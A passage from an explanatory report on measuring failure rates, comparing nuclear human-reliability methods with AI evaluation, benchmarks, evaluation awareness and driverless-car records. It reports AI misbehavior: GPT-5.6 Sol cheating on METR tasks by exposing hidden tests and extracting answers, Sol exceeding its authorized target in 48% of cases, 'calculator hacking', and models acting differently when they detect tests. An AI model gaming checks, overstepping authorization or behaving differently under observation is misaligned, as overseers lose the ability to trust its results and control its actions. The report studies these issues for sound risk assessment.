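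Checking HEPs this high would not take thousands of trials. If 50 recorded drills of moving the pump included seven failures, the rate would be 14%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 27%, which would rule out expert F's estimate of 0.01 for a sunny day. Checking the flood estimates would be harder, because a plant can't safely stage the conditions. The drills would also need typical workers, whereas plants first validated FLEX with a freshly trained "A team", according to the panel's scenario notes.

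### Comparing options

Supporters of such numbers can argue that rough HEPs are better than none when a plant has to decide where to spend its money. The panel thought that special reflective labels could reduce the HEP for the 18 breakers by a factor of 2 to 10, but in the flood scenario this would lower the combined HEP only from 0.69 to 0.66 or 0.67. If formal training reduced every HEP tenfold, the combined HEP would fall to about 0.10. Training would remain the better investment even if all the estimates were two or three times too high.

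The experts doubted that a change in core damage frequency was the right measure of FLEX. In an extreme emergency, people would use the equipment even if they were likely to fail, and a 50% chance of success would still be useful.

The argument against the numbers is that a risk model makes them look more reliable than they are. A figure such as 0.055 looks like a measurement, and the model does not show the disagreement among experts behind it. If the model then puts a plant just inside a safety limit, that result may depend on whether the team asked expert B or expert E.

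In their individual estimates, all six experts thought that moving the generator would be harder in a flood than on a sunny day, but their ratios ranged from 1.3 to 17. An analyst can rely on the direction of that effect but not on its size. For the declaration, the experts did not agree even on the direction.

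## How far do cheap repeated trials of AI systems solve the data shortage?

Cheap repeated trials can measure an AI system's failure rate well on one task under fixed conditions, which isn't possible with any human crew. They are much weaker evidence about its performance on other tasks or on tasks that take days, and about failures too rare to appear in any affordable number of runs.

Repeated trials might solve the data shortage for learned components, the parts of a system whose behavior comes from machine learning and not from explicit design. Testers can copy a learned component as often as they like and give every copy the same task, instructions and tools. If they keep the copies apart, the results aren't affected by boredom, learning from earlier runs or hints from colleagues about what is coming, as they can be with human subjects.

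### What copying solves

Software can log every run, so testers know exactly how many opportunities for error there were, whereas the Brookhaven researchers had to reconstruct that number for event reports. If a system fails in 3 of 10,000 runs, the 95% interval for its failure rate on that task is about 0.006% to 0.09%. A crew doing one-hour simulator runs day and night would need more than a year to complete 10,000 runs.

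Testers can also vary the conditions. Fifteen factors with two settings each give 32,768 combinations, far too many to test with human crews. Running an AI system 100 times in each combination takes about 3.3 million runs, which 1,000 copies would finish in under three days if each run lasted one minute.

Anyone with access to the same version of a model can repeat the test, whereas a crew changes between sessions. Testers can make the runs more reproducible by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a language model's choice of words. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless the tester wants to study the lower temperature itself. At zero temperature a model gives its most likely answer every time, so 100 runs provide no more information than one. Lowering the temperature can also change the failure rate. In one of Miller's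 examples, a model answers true-or-false questions correctly two thirds of the time at the normal temperature and three quarters of the time at zero, so its measured failure rate would fall from 33% to 25% with no change in the model's knowledge.

### When 10,000 runs are worth 200

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a system fails at a class of tasks, such as diagnosing faults from alarms, and runs 100 such tasks 100 times each. The system may pass some tasks almost every time and fail others almost every time. Then, after a few runs of a task, further runs add little to what the tester knows about it.

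The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the runs of one task are. It is 0 if the result of one run is no help in predicting another run of the same task, and 1 if all runs of a task end the same way. With m runs of each task, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is

effective sample size = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and the 10,000 runs are worth about 200. More runs of the same tasks hardly help, because the effective size can never exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ. The table assumes an observed failure rate of 10%:

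| Design | Total runs | Effective size (ρ = 0.5) | 95% margin around 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 100 | ± 5.9 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 182 | ± 4.4 points |
| 100 tasks, 100 runs each | 10,000 | 198 | ± 4.2 points |
| 1,000 tasks, 10 runs each | 10,000 | 1,818 | ± 1.4 points |
| 10,000 tasks, 1 run each | 10,000 | 10,000 | ± 0.6 points |

The correlation is the same quantity as dependence in THERP. If the average failure rate is p, the chance that a second run of a task fails after the first has failed is p + ρ(1 − p). With ρ = 0.5 this equals (1 + p)/2, the handbook's formula for high dependence, and with ρ = 1/7 it equals the formula for moderate dependence. A second copy is therefore a poor safeguard against the first one's mistakes. With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, it would fail in 55% of the cases where the first had failed.

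The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and testers have to estimate ρ from their own results. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which implies a ρ of 1/3. In that case, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and answering it six times cuts it by five ninths. Further repeats cannot cut it by more than two thirds in total.

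When every run succeeds, the results give no sign of how correlated runs of the same task are. If all 10,000 runs succeeded and were independent, the 3/n bound would put the failure rate below 0.03%. But the system might always fail on some kinds of task that were not among the 100 tested. If such tasks made up 3% of all tasks, a sample of 100 would still miss them about 5% of the time, so the bound for a new task is 3%, a hundred times higher.

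If a risk model needs the failure probability for one exactly specified task, every run of that task counts in full. But few real tasks are that fixed. A learned component that diagnoses ruptured steam generator tubes would receive slightly different readings each time, and each set of readings behaves partly like a new task.

### Groups of related questions

The same problem affects benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models, because many of the questions come in groups. The usual formula for the standard error treats every question as independent. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. Each term is the product of the two scores' differences from the overall average. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, most of these products are positive and the standard error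 grows.

Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error / usual error | Worth in independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions on each passage) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (each math problem in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
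| RACE-H (several questions on each passage) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H loses little, so grouping alone does not reveal how much information a test has lost. Testers have to measure it for each benchmark.

Repeated answers do help when comparing two models on the same test. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6 points. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates errors of this kind for language model tests. Its developers say the statistics are decades old but evaluators lacked a standard tool. They attribute Miller's threefold figure to sampling the same item repeatedly, although Miller measured it on groups of related questions.

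### Long tasks are few and expensive

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that this Anthropic model was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A risk analyst would treat the model's success as the dangerous event. The 95% interval for its probability, from 10 attempts, is about 7% to 65%.

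Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, one attempt would cost up to $100, and 3,000 attempts up to $300,000. The model was still improving with more tokens at that limit, so the 30% figure applies only to that budget.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts (95% confidence interval 26% to 88%). If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. A second simulated network gives stronger evidence of improvement, because the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and no earlier model had completed it.

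AISI also has a set of shorter cyber tasks, but only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six in every run. If the six were a random sample of long tasks, the system could still fail on up to 39% of similar tasks, however often AISI repeated the runs.

The research organization METR (2026) enlarged its suite of software tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five take 16 hours or more. METR also measures some models late or not at all because its capacity is limited, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

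METR uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long people need. The estimate therefore depends on human data, which are as scarce here as in control rooms. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The intervals widened by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10%, so the trend is more reliable than any single estimate.

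Pooling tasks by length also assumes that tasks that take people equally long are about equally hard for an AI system, much as analysts of simulator data assume that similar contexts have similar error rates. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

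### Deciding what counts as a failure

Automatic scoring makes large numbers of trials affordable, but it has to recognize failures correctly. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that supplies a model's instructions, tools and memory. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended mainly on how METR scored such runs:

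| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

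How testers count cheating also affects the failure rate. Suppose a system solves a task honestly in 40 of 100 runs, fails in 30 and cheats in 30. Its failure rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the tester discards those runs, and 30% if cheating counts as success. More runs would make each figure more precise but would not bring the three closer together. For a plant that needs the job done as instructed, cheating is clearly a failure. It is less clear how to count it for an analyst who wants to know the most a model could do, because a model that finds the answer key may or may not be able to solve the task without it.

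Scoring software can also reject correct work. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, found faulty tests. If the tests for 5% of tasks rejected every correct solution, a perfect system would have a measured failure rate of 5%, and more runs would not lower it. Small scoring errors matter more when real failures are rare. If a system truly fails once in 10,000 runs and the scorer wrongly rejects one correct run in 1,000, there will be about ten false failures for every real one.

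People can judge work that software cannot, but then the trials are no longer cheap. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Each score takes a specialist's time and, like many of the handbook's numbers, rests on a specialist's judgment.

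### Failures too rare to test for

Some safety requirements are beyond any practical test, as engineers had found with ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered the common requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They asked what a tester can conclude after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed a constant failure rate and a tester with no prior knowledge of it, and derived the chance that the program survives for a further time t:

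chance of no failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a one in two chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. For it to have an even chance of running a billion hours without failing, testers must already have seen it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 114 years.

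A tester can justify a stronger claim by starting with a strong prior belief, but the claim then depends mostly on that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a tester who wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the claim before testing. They doubted that a good development process could justify such a belief, because nobody had measured how often any process produced programs that reliable.

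Repairing faults during testing gives diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose testers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures in 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures in 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Testing time had risen almost twelvefold but the estimate less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a long run without failures afterwards before they can trust the system. Retraining an AI model raises the same difficulty because it can change the model's behavior in unintended ways. Trials of the old version then support claims about the new one only by analogy.

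Cheaper computing has moved these limits. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that faster machines had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Their example of a demanding requirement was that the protection system of the UK EPR, a proposed British reactor, should fail no more than once in a billion demands. By the 3/n bound, showing this takes three billion tests without a failure. If 1,000 computers each ran one test per second, they would finish in about five weeks. But the tester has to trust the test software and the oracle, the program that decides whether each response was right, because an oracle that overlooked one kind of failure would overlook it in every test.

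Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit on how low a failure rate testers can claim, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The lowest rate testers can support depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and how confident they need to be.

### Forecasting rare behavior from smaller samples

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not yet occurred in testing. For each query in a test set, they estimated the elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows a given unwanted behavior in one answer to that query. Nobody can make this measurement on a human crew. If a tester samples each query only once, a query that produces the behavior once in 10,000 answers will almost always look as safe as one that never does.

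The method takes the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extrapolates to larger sets using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. Under the method's assumptions, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the highest probability will be about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460, among 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 among 100,000.

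Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tested several Claude models on them. They forecast from between 100 and 1,000 queries and checked the forecasts against much larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries and extrapolated from that. They report average errors as logarithms, which the table converts into factors:

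| Forecast | Typical error, method based on the ten worst queries | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The choice of distribution matters greatly when extrapolating to rare events, although Swain and Guttmann thought it hardly affects a reliability analysis. The bell curve fits the ordinary queries but not the extreme ones. It underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten worst queries.

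Even the better method's forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value only 72% of the time, the same share that Kirwan's assessors achieved with three HRA methods on nuclear plant tasks. The average error was a factor of 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were wrong by far more than a factor of ten.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues also avoided repeated trials by calculating the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword directly from the model, which takes much less computing than sampling thousands of answers. This method can miss answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 queries. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would produce harmful instructions in more than half of its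 answers.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test set, because checking them at the scale of real use would take millions or billions of queries. They expect the method to work at that scale with only slightly more extrapolation. However, when they used it to choose which of two models should search for harmful queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew with the length of the extrapolation. The method also requires the test queries to resemble the ones users will send, and people who adapt their requests to get around a model's refusals will send different ones.

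## Do AI test results hold in the conditions of use?

AI test results hold in real use only when the test closely copies the conditions of use, and many tests do not. The software around a model can change its score by tens of points, and models can usually tell a standard test from an ordinary conversation. When OpenAI researchers built a test from real conversations, their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later measured, but one was 21 times too low.

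This is the same problem of ecological validity that simulators have, and extra runs do not solve it.

### One model, two harnesses

A benchmark tests a model together with its harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games.

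The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories, which is called compaction. ARC Prize ran both at several settings for how much the model reasons:

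| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects the score with the Provider Adapter but changes it by up to 45 points with the Standard harness. An analyst who applied the effect measured in one harness to the other would be badly wrong, so ratios don't necessarily transfer better than rates here either.

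OpenAI had found a similar gap with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction, which it uses in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an effect in the same direction.

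Mixing harnesses also distorts comparisons between models. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, describes how news coverage, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize now publishes both results because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, while a risk analyst needs results from the harness that the deployed system will use. If a plant used Astra in alarm-diagnosis software, neither ARC Prize harness would match that software. A score of 99.9% also does not imply a failure rate of 0.1%, because the score compares the model's efficiency with a human baseline and does not measure the share of tasks completed.

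### Models that recognize tests

Crews in a simulator always know that they are in one. Models have to infer it, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily they can. They gave records of work by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to separate copies of it, which judged whether each record came from a test or from real use. Other monitors searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written during the work:

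| Source of the records | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | Reasoning about the oversight process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

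The copies relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Their mistakes about real conversations seemed to occur largely when users were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

A model that can identify a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested while it works. It can also distinguish tests from real use internally without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, applied to six models. In every model, the probe ranked a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time at the best layer, against 50% for guessing. Developers who monitor only what a model writes can miss this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a new model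 mentioned testing at similar rates in safety tests and ordinary traffic, except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards. The report cautions that a lack of mentions is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

It is less clear how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior than whether models can recognize tests. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which explicit reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions in tests for scheming, and removing that reasoning could increase them. This effect would make test results too optimistic. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the bias can also go the other way: a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

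Other results suggest that many models behave much the same whether or not they think they are being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two earlier studies. The first, from 2025, measured the compliance gap, which is the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and how often it complies when it does not. The gap exceeded one percentage point in only five of 25 models. The second, from 2026, found that models' written awareness of a test had limited effect on their behavior. This earlier work was all in English. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that a model's ability to detect a test, its tendency to change behavior because of it, and the ease of controlling either can diverge substantially.

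If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the measured rate of misbehavior can be far from the real one. Suppose, with invented rates, that a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks it takes for tests and in 1% of others. If it recognizes 99.5% of test tasks and mistakes 5.4% of real ones for tests, the measured rate will be about 0.10% and the real rate about 0.95%. Running more of the same tests would not close this roughly ninefold gap.

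### Unfamiliar inputs and hostile users

Test environments also tend to be tidier than real ones. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that plants hazards in the environment of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. For each run, the task's ordinary grader checks only whether the final state is right, while a second program searches the databases and the agent's action log and messages for seven kinds of failure.

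One such failure follows a fault during a database change. The agent should check whether the change went through before trying again. If it retries without checking, it can still pass the task as long as the change isn't applied twice, but the same habit could charge a customer twice on another occasion. In one example, a model met the same fault twice. It checked one time and blindly retried the other. The test also records the share of runs in which a planted cue reached the agent, which supplies the denominator for an error rate.

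Users who search for failures are a harder problem because they choose the inputs. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), an engineer runs a component, such as a detector for personal data, on labeled examples and takes the observed failure rate as its failure probability. The engineer can justify using that rate for repeated calls by assuming that an attacker cannot influence the inputs.

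Suppose the detector misses one message in 1,000 and an agent uses it 50 times in a run. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 5%. An attacker who finds a wording that the detector always misses can raise that chance to nearly 100% without changing the test result. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare behavior have the same weakness.

### A new model every few months

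Test results also go out of date when the developer replaces the model. Williams and colleagues studied four deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. Nuclear analysts still use a handbook from 1983, but the operators it describes have changed far less than these models.

Some of an old model's record remains useful for its successor. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the measured rates of nine of 20 kinds of misbehavior changed by less than a factor of 1.5. But an old record can't include failures that first appear in the new model, such as the "calculator hacking" introduced by GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search.

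Rates can also shift far more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. A security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, informed the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in products, went beyond its target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

A Bayesian analyst could use Sol's failure rate as the prior for Astra, but would have to decide how much weight to give it. If Astra had completed 100 runs without a failure (an invented number), a prior weighted as 10 runs would give an estimated failure rate of 4.4%, and one weighted as 100 runs would give 24%. Astra's runs alone would give a 95% upper bound of about 3%. Sol's data would make the estimate worse in this case, but the analyst could not know that without testing Astra.

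Rates can vary even while a model stays in service. Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during that time, so the researchers could not separate the effect of those updates from other causes.

### Building a test from real conversations

Williams and colleagues simulated a model's deployment before its release to forecast how often it would misbehave in use. They took conversations that ChatGPT users had held with the previous model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of replies with each kind was the forecast. After the release,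 the same grader measured the rates in real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

The simulated conversations resembled real ones. Copies of GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of them to be tests, and 5.4% of real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but the forecasts used a method they had changed after the model's release.

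In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while a set of prompts that had triggered misbehavior before, which OpenAI normally uses, did so in seven. Because there were so few cases, the 95% intervals for the success rates are wide, at 64% to 99.8% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for the prompts.

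Forecast and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs from three releases. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but it was not significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.66). It was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. A developer does not know before release which rates will change that much.

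The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, with 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies predicted and 35.2 measured. To find the cause, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users wrote. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

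Conditions of use are harder to reproduce in a test when the model uses tools. A coding agent may use hundreds of tools in one task, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. When the simulator had no extra help, a GPT-5.4 judge comparing pairs of simulated and real work mistook the simulated work for the real work in only 11.6% of them. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

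A forecast can match the outcome even when both rates are wrong, because a misbehavior that the grader overlooks would be missing from both. The main study also excluded business customers, software that reaches the models through OpenAI's programming interface, and conversations with attached files. The study could detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared in at least about one reply in 33,000 (0.003%). Williams and colleagues still recommend deliberately difficult tests for rarer dangers.

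Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is close enough to give outsiders a rough idea of which failures are common.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best record of real use among systems with learned components, because researchers can count both crashes and miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver in four US metropolitan areas by December 2025, and reached 200 million in February 2026.

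The comparisons with human drivers cover fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes work by Kusano and colleagues, who compared Waymo's crashes over 7.1 million miles with human rates from the research literature. Another team used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles:

| Measure, per mile | Comparison group | Reduction for Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | Human benchmarks from the literature | 80% |
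| Crashes reported to the police | Human benchmarks from the literature | 55% |
| Claims for bodily injury | All drivers | 92% |
| Claims for bodily injury | Drivers of the newest cars with driver assistance | 90% |
| Claims for property damage | All drivers | 88% |
| Claims for property damage | Drivers of the newest cars with driver assistance | 86% |

Kusano and colleagues later extended their comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

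The insurance results varied little with the choice of comparison group but a lot with the type of event counted. Waymo's rate was 45% of the human rate for crashes reported to the police and 20% for crashes with an injury. The human rates are also uncertain because drivers do not report every crash, and the researchers had to correct for that.

Fatal crashes are too rare for this record to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about two in 170.7 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in none, the 3/n bound would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Showing that the cars are safer than average would take 210 to 270 million miles without a fatal crash, and showing that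 their rate is at most a fifth of the human one would take more than a billion. The national average also includes every kind of road, while Waymo's miles come from a few cities.

A new city raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Americans have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. If a self-driving car drove its first million miles in a new city without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate would be about 3 per million miles, so those miles alone could not show that it was safer than people there. Anyone who claims it is safer has to rely on its record in other cities, where the roads, weather and drivers are different.

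*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. If total crashes fall by half and intersection crashes by three quarters, the share of crashes at intersections halves. But that share would be the same if both rates were ten times higher, so the method has the same denominator problem as the old incident reports and can't show how often crashes happen.

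### From a benchmark score to a probability

No comparable record exists for the harms that most worry AI developers and regulators, such as attacks that a criminal carries out with a model's help. Analysts have borrowed the structure of a PRA, but they have to convert test scores into probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses bands for this step. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and assign a risk level with written assumptions instead of a single probability.

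In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the probability that a crime group succeeds in creating malware for an attack on a large company. The experts received a baseline of 25% for a group without AI, a figure forecasters had estimated in another study. They then saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, ordered by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its AI model could solve.

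Nine experts took part in an online workshop, in two groups. After excluding two who had misread the question and losing two who left early, the researchers had five sets of answers to all the questions. These are the final estimates, after discussion:

| Hardest task the AI can solve, by fastest human time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
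| 42 minutes | 35% to 45% | 27% to 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32% to 45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55% to 60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70% to 75% | 38% |

Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them greatly. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than isolated puzzles and that few criminals know how to use a model well. The average answer for the hardest task is 58%, but every expert's answer is at least 12 points away from it.

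Each group discussed the tasks only among its own members, so the split may partly reflect how the experts were grouped. They had 15 minutes per task, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate with each one because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles would not help, because the experts disagree about what the puzzles show. They recommend uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

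A larger project applied the idea to whole cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each of which multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the procedure and cites the nuclear industry's use of expert elicitation as a precedent. For each factor and each of five levels of AI ability, an expert gives a low value, a high value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lies between the low and high values.

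The model of ransomware attacks on small companies alone required 50 such estimates from each expert. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to work on that model. Their estimates of the number of attackers and the amount of damage varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. One expert's estimate with AI help was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

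For the other models, the team used simulated experts, copies of a language model given five invented professional backgrounds. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Surprisingly, the simulated experts' estimates also showed a fall in expected damage from two kinds of attack when attackers use current AI. The team attributed this partly to a belief that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But the simulated experts also gave narrower, more symmetric ranges than the baseline, and cutting off the long upper tail of a skewed distribution lowers its mean, so part of the fall may be an artifact of those ranges. Murray and his co-authors advise against using the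 exact numbers for decisions.

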